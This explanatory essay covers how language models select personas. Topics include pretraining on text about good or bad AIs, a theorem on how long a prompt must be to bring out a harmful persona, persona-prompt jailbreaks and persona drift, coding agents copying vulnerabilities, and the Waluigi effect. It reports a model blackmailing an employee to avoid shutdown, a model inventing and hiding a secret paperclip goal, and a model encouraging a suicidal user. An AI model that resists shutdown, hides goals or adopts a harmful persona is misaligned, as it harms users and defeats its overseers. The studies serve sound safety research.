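Post-training soon teaches the network that the assistant is an AI, and the network then conditions on that fact. Suppose one in 10,000 speakers in the training text is an AI, and 40% of those AIs are hostile to humans. The prior probability that a speaker is a hostile AI is one in 25,000, but it rises to 40% once the context establishes that the speaker is an AI. The AIs in the training text can therefore strongly influence the assistant even if they are a tiny share of all speakers, and until recently most talking AIs were fictional characters.

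Marks and colleagues, for example, asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, planned how to keep it hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. The paperclip maximiser, an AI that sacrifices everything else to paperclip production, is a stock figure in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would reward that goal. They think the network generated a plausible secret for an AI character, based on what people have written about AIs.

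The experimenters' opening already implied a secret goal, so the completion does little to show that Claude has one. It is still good evidence of which AIs the network draws on when it has to invent something about the assistant. Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes bring up paperclips and world domination too. They also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that internal features related to chatbots such as Alexa and to computer-game characters are often active while a model is talking to a user.

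Still, the assistant draws on humans as well as machines. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

### Changing the AIs in the training text

If the assistant imitates AIs in the training text, changing how the text portrays them should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AIs. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality material, in a shorter stage called midtraining.

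The evaluation uses 4,174 scenarios, with questions that Claude Opus 4.5 generated from writings on AI safety. In each scenario, an AI has to choose between an action its developers would want and a misaligned one, which is usually attractive because it brings the AI resources or helps it avoid being shut down. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to its own values.

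For each of 2,671 of these scenarios, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, for a total of nearly 15 million. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and both sets include its reasons for rejecting the alternative. When Tice and colleagues used either set throughout training, it made up about 1% of the training text. They used the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, to check whether the effects would spread.

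Another model had most discussion of AI removed instead. A keyword filter discarded 9.3% of the web text, including anything that mentioned HAL 9000 or OpenAI, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies. These are the percentages of misaligned choices in the scenarios with matching documents, with no added instruction about how to behave after post-training:

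| Text about AIs | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Most of it removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Badly behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the very end | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
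| Well-behaved AIs added at the very end | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, and post-training did not erase it. The effect carried over to the scenarios without matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the text only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding it throughout, and took less than a tenth as much text. Adding the text also lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

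The evidence on bad AIs is more mixed. A model that guesses between two options will make the misaligned choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could just reflect more guessing. On the scenarios without matching documents, the model that scored 51% did no worse than the ordinary one. The 67% and 74% for models that saw the bad examples late are much harder to dismiss. The filter's results also support the idea that existing text about AIs does some harm, but the filter removed technical and neutral writing about AI as well as depictions of bad AIs, so the results don't show that those depictions caused the harm.

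The most surprising result is that the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned after post-training (26.9%) than the one trained on ordinary text. The same happened when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless (21% against 34%), and on the scenarios without matching documents (19% against 29%). More descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant only when developers add them late, though Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing this effect without that condition.

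Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cite two 2025 papers, by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, in which toxic text in pretraining helped models learn to represent toxic output and made the final models safer. A network trained on text without insults may have no clear representation of insults for post-training to suppress. The idea also fits the weak results of filtering. Most of the documents about good AIs also expose the network to harmful options, which the AI in them often considers before rejecting.

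This explanation is tentative. Early in midtraining, the model trained from the start on text about bad AIs became markedly less misaligned, although the proportion of bad examples in its training text had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this drop. They also trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, and their error bars cover differences in prompt wording rather than chance differences between training runs.

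The benefits of the good examples were also fairly narrow. The examples had little effect on tests of general personality. Their benefits lasted through a later round of fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions, but when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned, regardless of which documents about AIs were in their pretraining data. And OLMo-3 7B, a public model of similar size that had none of these documents added, made the misaligned choice 15% of the time, so a model can reach a low rate without them.

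### Teaching with stories

Anthropic has applied the same idea to a much more widely publicised behaviour. In 2025 tests, models played an AI at a fictional organisation that was about to shut it down. Some, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose an employee's affair unless he stopped the shutdown. In May 2026, the company said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026).

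The research behind that statement is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI acting on its own through tools. Kutasov and colleagues argue that in a situation this training did not cover, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs. In one test, which offered the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

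The example of the unlocked safe suggests why such a scenario might be so dangerous. An office worker who discovers a manager's affair and does nothing about it leaves no written record. Most texts in which an affair comes to light just as someone is about to lose everything are probably stories, where characters act on what they know.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the expectation by training on documents written by a language model. Some discussed the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that live up to it. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor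 of 1.3 to 3.

The result is strong evidence that stories about AIs can change how an assistant behaves, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues did not trace the behaviour to particular texts, although other researchers have matched persona features to passages in web documents. They also reduced the misbehaviour to a few percent or less by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Those conversations contained no good AIs from fiction, so a remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem.

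Stories had much less effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Most of a novel is about other characters and scenery. Tice and colleagues also suspect that their small models could not apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dramatic choice. Anthropic's stories, by contrast, describe the character's reasoning and inner state, and Anthropic used them on more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of these factors matters.

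How long the effects of such training last seems to depend on the amount of training text and on what training follows. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on fewer than 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The two models differed in more than format, since the first saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage was gone after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted through a far longer post-training, but they had used about a thousand times as much text. In Anthropic's experiments, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmless behaviour, which is an easier test than training on something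 unrelated.

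## How prompts and long conversations select dangerous personas

A base model gives some weight to poisoners and professional swindlers, because its training text includes the words of people or characters like them. These are tail personas, which have a very small prior weight. That small weight limits the risk only as long as nothing in the context favours the persona.

Suppose that a model writing documents from scratch includes a harmful passage in one document out of a million. We want to know how often it does so when the document begins with a particular context c. By the definition of conditional probability,

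P(harm | c) = P(harm and c) / P(c) ≤ P(harm) / P(c)

The inequality holds because the harmful documents that begin with c are only some of the harmful documents. The bound is useful when c is common. If one document in ten begins with c, for example, at most one in 100,000 of those documents is harmful. But most contexts are so rare that the bound rules nothing out. A fifty-token passage, at three bits per token, has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵, and dividing one in a million by that gives a number far above 1.

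A context isn't dangerous just because it is rare. A complaint about a particular lawnmower is also extremely improbable, word for word, and harm hardly ever follows it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(harm | c) = P(harm) × P(c | harm) / P(c)

The risk is multiplied by the ratio of c's frequency among harmful documents to its frequency among all documents. The inequality describes the worst case, in which every harmful document begins with c.

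A small P(harm) protects someone who samples contexts at random from the model's own distribution. If P(harm) is one in a million, at most two in a million of those contexts can have a 50% or higher chance of leading to harm, because any more would push the overall rate above one in a million. But users' contexts don't come from that distribution. Some users choose a context because it points to a bad persona, and others come across one by accident.

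### Six sentences to even odds

Suppose a persona has a prior weight of one in a million, and it is ten times as likely as any other persona to produce each sentence in the context. Its odds start at 1 to 999,999, and every sentence multiplies them by ten. Its weight is about 0.1% after three sentences, 1% after four, 9% after five, 50% after six and 99% after eight. Someone who sampled replies after the fourth sentence would see the persona in about one reply in a hundred, and might well think the model is safe.

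The number of sentences needed to bring the persona to even odds is the logarithm of the starting odds against it, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which each sentence multiplies the odds in its favor. If that factor is ten, a developer who cut the persona's prior weight from one in a million to one in a billion would raise the number of sentences only from six to nine.

The calculation assumes that each of the six sentences is independent evidence, as with the swindler's sentences. It also assumes that nobody else writes like the persona, which is often false. Suppose the persona is a poisoner, and one writer in 10,000 is a crime novelist who produces such sentences just as often. After six sentences, the novelist is still a hundred times as likely as the poisoner, whose weight is about 1% instead of 50%. This lowers the risk only if the novelist's next paragraph would be less harmful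 than the poisoner's.

### How long the prompt has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ behaves badly in some respect, P₊ behaves well, and α is the prior weight of the bad component. They suppose that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem then needs three assumptions:

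- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad component has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, no matter what text came before.
- The two components stay distinguishable. If we sample text from P₋, each new sentence has to favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, and for any small number ε, there is a prompt after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. Its length, in sentences, is

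(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With a weight of one in a million and a factor of ten per sentence, log(1/α) is 13.8 and β is 2.3, so the first term gives the same six sentences as before. The other two terms cover the sentences needed to go from even odds to near-complete dominance by the bad component. For an ε of 0.01, they add 2.6 sentences, for a total of about nine.

The prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, but it is inversely proportional to β. Making a behaviour rarer therefore helps little if it also makes the behaviour easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training does both. In their experiments with Llama 2, released in 2023, β was about five times as large for the post-trained model as for the base model.

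For the models and behaviours they tested, they estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30, a prior weight of between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β at 5 to 20. In one case, log(1/α) divided by β came to three sentences. Nobody can extract P₋ from a network, so these numbers describe a substitute, a copy of the model that they fine-tuned to behave badly.

Two common safeguards increase the length of the prompt needed to select a dangerous persona, but they don't make it impossible. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. Sampling n replies and keeping the best adds log n divided by β, which is two sentences for a hundred replies in the example above.

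How much the theorem tells us about real models depends on its assumptions. The split in two and the weight above zero are easy to grant for a base model, since a mixture can describe any predictor and log loss punishes zero probabilities without limit. The assumptions about P₋ are more demanding. It has to behave badly after every possible prompt, but even a professional swindler writes birthday cards. It also has to remain distinguishable, and the fraudster who copies honest letters word for word has a β of zero. (Wolf and colleagues prove a weaker result for cases where β shrinks slowly as the text gets longer.)

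The score applies to single sentences, but real harm often depends on a whole text. The theorem also assumes that the prompt is the only way to influence the model's behaviour. It does not apply when a developer checks the output with a separate system or adjusts the network's internal activity as it writes. Wolf and colleagues recommend adjusting the internal activity for this reason.

### Flawed code and careless programmers

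The same calculation applies whether or not anyone wanted the bad persona. Suppose careless programmers wrote 20% of the code in a corpus, and a certain mistake occurs in 30% of their files but only 3% of everyone else's. If a user makes that mistake by accident, the weight of careless programmers rises from 20% to 71%. A good predictor should then assign a higher probability to further mistakes, even though the user wants the rest of the program to be correct.

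Code suits experiments on accidental selection because researchers can run it to see whether it works. In an early example, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, a language model fine-tuned on Python. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could with a clean prompt, even when told to write correct code. This gap grew with the size of the model, although larger models still wrote more correct code overall. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) suggests that buggy code probably comes before more buggy code in the training text, so a larger model, which fits that text better, imitates the pattern better.

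A model that fails to complete buggy code correctly may have missed the bug rather than imitated a careless author. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed an operator in unfinished programs and asked models to complete them. For one model with about 2 billion parameters, changing one operator cut the pass rate by more than half. But the wrong operator stays in the finished program, so even a careful programmer would fail the test unless they noticed the error and worked round it.

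Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 places in open-source Java projects where a developer had written a bug and later fixed it. They gave seven models the code before the faulty line and asked for the next line. On average, each model came closer to the corrected version 151 times and closer to the bug 149 times. The prompts did not include the bugs, so the models were not copying them from context, as the title might suggest. Of the buggy lines the models wrote, 44% matched the historical bug exactly (83% for GPT-4o), which looks more like memory of particular files than a guess about the kind of person who wrote them.

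The best evidence on current systems is from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models that explore and edit a collection of files on their own. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, an agent had to fill in a missing piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. Both tasks in a pair were the same, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. Insecure code elsewhere in the project lowered the share of secure solutions for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35 on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models still have this weakness.

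In a second set of 96 tasks, agents had to write a new web application in a folder next to unrelated, finished applications. The effects here were much smaller. Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made both effects stronger. Compared with that instruction, telling them to be careful not to copy bugs reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones.

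These agents might have inferred that a careless programmer was at work, or they might only have copied the nearest example. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues surrounded the new application with code whose flaws could not occur in it. Careless programmers make all sorts of mistakes, so an agent that had inferred one should still have written less secure code, but security barely changed. When asked to explain their insecure choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. Such explanations are weak evidence about how a network works, but they agree with the experiment. When asked to review their own insecure code, the agents found the vulnerability 70% of the time.

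There is therefore good evidence that context can accidentally select how a model behaves, and the effect can be strong. In current coding agents, the evidence that context selects a whole character rather than a local habit is weaker than the mixture formula might lead us to expect. For someone running the software, a copied flaw is still as dangerous as one that a careless persona would have made.

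### Naming the persona

A user can select a persona by naming it. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, did this with the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They gave the model a general instruction to speak exactly like a given person, then asked it for remarks about countries, religions, professions and so on. Most requests were for something bad. An automatic classifier rated each remark's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating out of five attempts. They also measured how often the model responded to a request for something toxic instead of declining.

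| Persona | Toxicity | Probability of responding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Changing one word in the instruction raised toxicity from 0.06 to 0.62. The persona "a normal person" was hardly more toxic than the default assistant, but it responded to such requests about three times as often. Among named people, toxicity averaged 0.40 for dictators, 0.29 for journalists and 0.15 for businesspeople. These differences reflect the model's picture of each group. Each score uses the most toxic of five attempts, so it overstates the toxicity of a persona's typical reply.

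In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three later models with openly available weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With no persona, these models gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions. When the prompt assigned a persona likely to go along with the request, the rate rose to 65.3 to 88.5%. Deshpande and colleagues measured toxic language instead and chose their personas for variety, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether models became more or less susceptible between 2023 and these releases. Both studies do show that a model can behave well by default and very badly under another persona.

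The three models are also much weaker than today's leading systems, and Lu and colleagues tested them without the step-by-step reasoning that those systems use. The same rates may not apply to current assistants.

### The model's own replies as evidence

In a conversation, the context includes the model's own replies. The model conditions on them just as it does on text that a person typed, so in an author mixture each reply is new evidence about who is speaking.

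Suppose a language model assigns 99% probability to a careful adviser and 1% to a flatterer. When a user describes a theory of the universe, the flatterer would call it brilliant 80% of the time and the adviser 20% of the time. If the reply calls it brilliant, the flatterer's odds increase by a factor of four and his probability rises to 3.9%. After four such replies, it is 72%. The adviser may have produced the first of these replies, but it still made the text look more like a flatterer's.

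A cautious reply has the opposite effect, and in an exact mixture the two effects balance out on average, as they did for the swindler. Here the weight has about a one in five chance of rising from 1% to 3.9%, and otherwise it falls to 0.25%. So the model's own replies can push a conversation in either direction, but they don't make a bad persona the expected result.

Users can shift a model from adviser to flatterer without meaning to. If someone regenerates every cautious reply until an enthusiastic one appears, the replies left in the conversation fit a flatterer better than an adviser. The user's own messages also affect which persona the model imitates, because people write differently to a confidant than to a consultant.

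Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for conversations. If the model refuses a bad request, the refusal is evidence for the good component and makes further refusals more likely. The amount of text needed to bring out the bad component therefore increases in proportion to the length of the model's replies. This version needs stronger assumptions than the one for a single prompt, including that the bad component is always more likely than the good one to produce a given bad sentence.

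Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model treats bad text in its context as evidence about its own character. They placed eight pieces of reckless advice, on finance or extreme sports, before a question that was usually about neither topic. In one version, the advice appeared as answers to earlier questions, and the model answered the next one. In the other, the same advice appeared in documents for the model to consult. Another model judged the replies.

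Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time after the documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often after the series of answers. The difference was about as large on questions unrelated to money, danger or health. We would roughly expect this from the author mixture, because someone who has just given eight pieces of reckless advice is probably reckless, while someone who quotes a reckless adviser may not be.

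Other results in the study fit this account less well. When Liu and colleagues put the bad advice into the assistant's actual earlier turns, where it should have been the clearest evidence of its persona, the rate of misaligned replies was at most 4.8%. The rate rose by about 45 points in Gemini only when the user also asked the model to continue in the same manner, and obedience to that request explains the rise as well as a change of persona does. The effect of the financial advice was also strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. Under the simple arithmetic, more examples of the same kind should never make the good persona more likely.

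The effect also varies by model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, and Liu and colleagues found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. One possible reason is that post-training keeps the weight of the assistant persona so close to 1 that a few bad replies hardly change it. Kang and colleagues' finding that a post-trained model has nearly the same personality in every context supports this explanation. But a long conversation of another kind may still lower the weight, even if eight bad examples do not.

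### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from its assistant persona during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues looked in the network's internal activity for a number that shows how close the model is to that persona at any moment.

The researchers started with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and demon. For each role they wrote five instructions to play it and combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged how fully each reply expressed the role, and the researchers discarded the replies that fell short. They averaged the activity at a middle layer of the network over the remaining replies. The result for each role is a list of numbers, or vector,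 which we can think of as the role's position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the default assistant.

A standard method called principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very close to the evaluator end, but far from the extremes of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average position of the default assistant minus the average position of the fully played roles. A model's position on this axis, called its projection, measures how much its activity resembles the default assistant's.

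To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it. Pushing away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After a push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing harder often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant reduced harmful answers under the persona prompts described earlier.

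The evidence that this direction already exists in base models comes from Gemma and Llama. Pushing their base versions towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed near the assistant end throughout the coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user, and without any attempt to make them misbehave.

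Individual messages followed the same pattern. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a revision kept a model close to the assistant. Four kinds of message moved it away:

- demands that it reflect on its own workings
- demands for a description of what its existence feels like
- requests to write in a particular author's voice
- disclosures of emotional distress

A numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before. If so, the build-up of the model's own replies contributes less to persona drift than the example of the flatterer suggests. But the two causes are hard to separate,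 because the user's latest message is partly a response to what the model has said. If the model has just praised a user's theory, the user will write a different next message than if it had expressed doubts.

The movement is also reversible. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a dealer in illegal financial information and moved far from the assistant end. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the repetitions, whereas before it had consistently complied.

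Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations in which the first turn combined one of the 275 roles with one of ten harmless questions, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance from the assistant isn't itself harmful. The angel and the demon were about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A model that leaves the assistant persona may adopt a better character, a worse one or one that is merely odd, and its position on this one axis doesn't distinguish between them.

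Over a long discussion of AI consciousness, Qwen went from giving hedged answers to calling the simulated user a pioneer of a new kind of mind, while the user mentioned that relatives were worried about them. In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognising it as a reference to suicide. In both cases, the model's position had moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis before it gave these harmful replies.

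Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping. At each step it checks the model's position on the axis and, if that is too far from the assistant end, moves it back to a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal activity at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the threshold. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to h to raise the position to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collection of replies, close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

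Capping reduced harmful answers under persona prompts by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the user messages from the conversations about consciousness and distress, the capped models' replies included doubts about the user's theory and suggestions to contact other people.

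Capping reduced measured ability only slightly, partly because Lu and colleagues tuned it carefully. They tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the one that best balanced safety and ability. They judged safety with the same kind of persona prompts for which they report the improvement. If a model had answered 80% of harmful requests, a 60% reduction would still leave it answering about 32%. None of the four tests covers the abilities that capping seems most likely to damage, such as writing convincingly in the voice of a character very unlike an assistant. A capped Qwen would still take on a role, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how well it played one.

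## The Waluigi effect and the argument for opposite personas

A model that stops playing the assistant could adopt many other characters. In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that the assistant's opposite is unusually easy to bring out. Nardo claimed that training a good trait into a language model makes it easier for users to elicit the exact opposite of that trait. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, in which Luigi, the hero's good-natured brother, has a spiteful rival called Waluigi. Nardo uses "luigi" for the character a developer wants and "waluigi" for its opposite.

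In the running example, the prompt contains a dialogue between Alice and a chatbot called Bob. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Bob may really dislike croissants, or he may love them and be hiding it from Alice. Both characters fit the dialogue, so an author mixture gives some weight to each. The waluigi is the second Bob, who hides the opposite trait.

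### What "easier" could mean

Let G be text that establishes a good character, and let W be the hidden opposite. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | G) / P(W) = P(G | W) / P(G)

So the text raises the weight of the hidden opposite whenever he is more likely than the average speaker to produce it. A con man posing as an honest adviser easily meets this condition, because he sounds like an honest adviser far more often than most people do.

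Suppose that 1% of speakers are honest advisers, 0.01% are liars posing as honest advisers, and the rest are neither. Honest advisers use a certain opening half the time, the liars use it 40% of the time, and everyone else uses it 0.1% of the time. After that opening, the liars' weight rises 66-fold, from 0.01% to 0.66%, but the honest advisers' weight rises from 1% to 83%. The odds of a liar against an honest adviser fall slightly, from 1:100 to 1:125.

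The Waluigi effect is therefore plausible if it means only that a good description makes a hidden opposite more probable than he was among all speakers, but much less plausible if it means that the model will behave worse. One commenter on Nardo's post found the stronger claim bizarre, arguing that OpenAI's training had made mean replies from ChatGPT harder to get and that people noticed the remaining ones because they had become surprising.

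### Rules and their violations

Nardo presents three arguments as versions of one explanation. One is that rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, readers should expect to find users discussing them there. A law against motorbike gangs suggests that the country has motorbike gangs. If a novel opens with Bob reciting the approved opinion of croissants, he will probably join the resistance by the last chapter. A language model would learn this pattern and extend it to rules it has never seen.

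The premise about text is probably right, at least for unusual rules. The rule may reduce the behaviour it forbids and still be evidence of that behaviour, because a predictor relies on correlation, not causation. Suppose pink elephants come up on 1% of forums without the rule and 30% of forums with it. A base model should then treat the topic as 30 times as likely on a forum with the rule as on one without it.

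But the topic still doesn't come up on 70% of the forums that have the rule, and the person who breaks the rule is usually not the person who posted it. To predict what Bob will do, we need to know how often people who say they agree with a rule later break it. The forum and motorbike gang examples provide no evidence about that. The novel does, but only if the model treats the conversation as a novel of that kind.

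Nardo makes a better case that exaggerated praise backfires. If a prompt describes Alice as smart, honest and helpful, a base model should make her answers more accurate, because accurate answers tend to follow such descriptions. If it describes Jane as perfectly benevolent with an IQ of 9,000, the text is almost certainly fiction, and probably bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, since novelists write that too. Nardo borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's phrase "there is no outside-text" to mean that the model doesn't have to take any part of the prompt as reliable.

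A commenter replied that post-training does provide something outside the text, because it changes the network's internal numbers directly and so isn't a statement that the model could treat as unreliable. Another commenter pointed out that Nardo had not measured the effect of modest or absurd praise. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, ChatGPT became less toxic when told to speak like "a good person", so a plain statement of good character did not backfire there.

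### Traits and their signs

Another of the arguments concerns the information needed to specify a character. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT might be polite at +0.8, smart at +0.3, deceitful at −0.2 and racist at −0.7. The traits are complicated concepts, but each number takes only a few bits to write down, or a single bit if we keep only the sign. Nardo expresses this with Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing:

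K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

Someone who already has a description of a good character needs far less information to specify its opposite, because they only have to reverse its traits. So after developers have done the hard work of specifying a good assistant, a user can reverse it with little effort.

Some evidence suggests that a network can hold a trait and its opposite close together. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented agents, the network seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before giving the one that suited the agent.

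Flipping just one trait also takes little extra information. If a character has 32 traits, specifying which one to flip takes five bits. Flipping every trait on ChatGPT's list gives someone rude, stupid, racist and deceitful, who would have trouble deceiving people. Flipping only honesty gives a polite and intelligent liar, who is much more dangerous and takes about as little information to specify. The argument therefore gives no particular reason to expect the exact opposite of the original character. One commenter observed that evil twins in fiction usually differ from the original in one important respect, and that DAN, a rule-breaking persona that users often gave ChatGPT in early 2023, was still friendly and informative.

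A short description also doesn't keep a character probable once the evidence counts against it. Suppose the liar's description is five bits longer than the honest adviser's, and each extra bit halves the prior weight. The odds of the liar start at 1 to 32. If the assistant gives ten true answers, each half as likely to come from the liar as from the honest adviser, the odds drop to 1 to 32,768. They stay near 1 to 32 only if the liar tells the truth almost as reliably as the honest adviser.

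Nardo suspects that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure and proposes the "semiotic complexity" of a character X instead, defined as −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the model's own prior weight on X. This is more relevant, but it makes the argument circular. Saying that the opposite character has low semiotic complexity given the good character just means that the model gives it a high weight given the good character, which is what Nardo set out to prove.

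The sign may not be a small part of the description. A commenter counted four tokens in a prompt that introduces Picard, the starship captain from *Star Trek*, as a speaker in a dialogue, and five in a version with an evil Picard. A famous name conveys many traits in two tokens, so the word "evil" is a substantial part of the total. For simple traits, describing a persona as the opposite of another may not shorten the description at all. A base model can write a rude person without any training in politeness, since rude people are common in its training text.

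It is also unclear what counts as the exact opposite of a complicated character. Someone who isn't honest could lie about everything, lie only for profit or not care what is true. One commenter noted that the opposite of an AI that maximises paperclips is presumably one that minimises them, which seems about equally bad.

### Heroes and villains

Stories tend to pair a protagonist with an antagonist who has the opposite traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family. An experienced viewer can predict that someone cruel and greedy will soon arrive, and Cruella De Vil does. A language model trained on thousands of novels can make the same prediction, so Nardo concludes that describing a hero will also lead the model to produce a villain.

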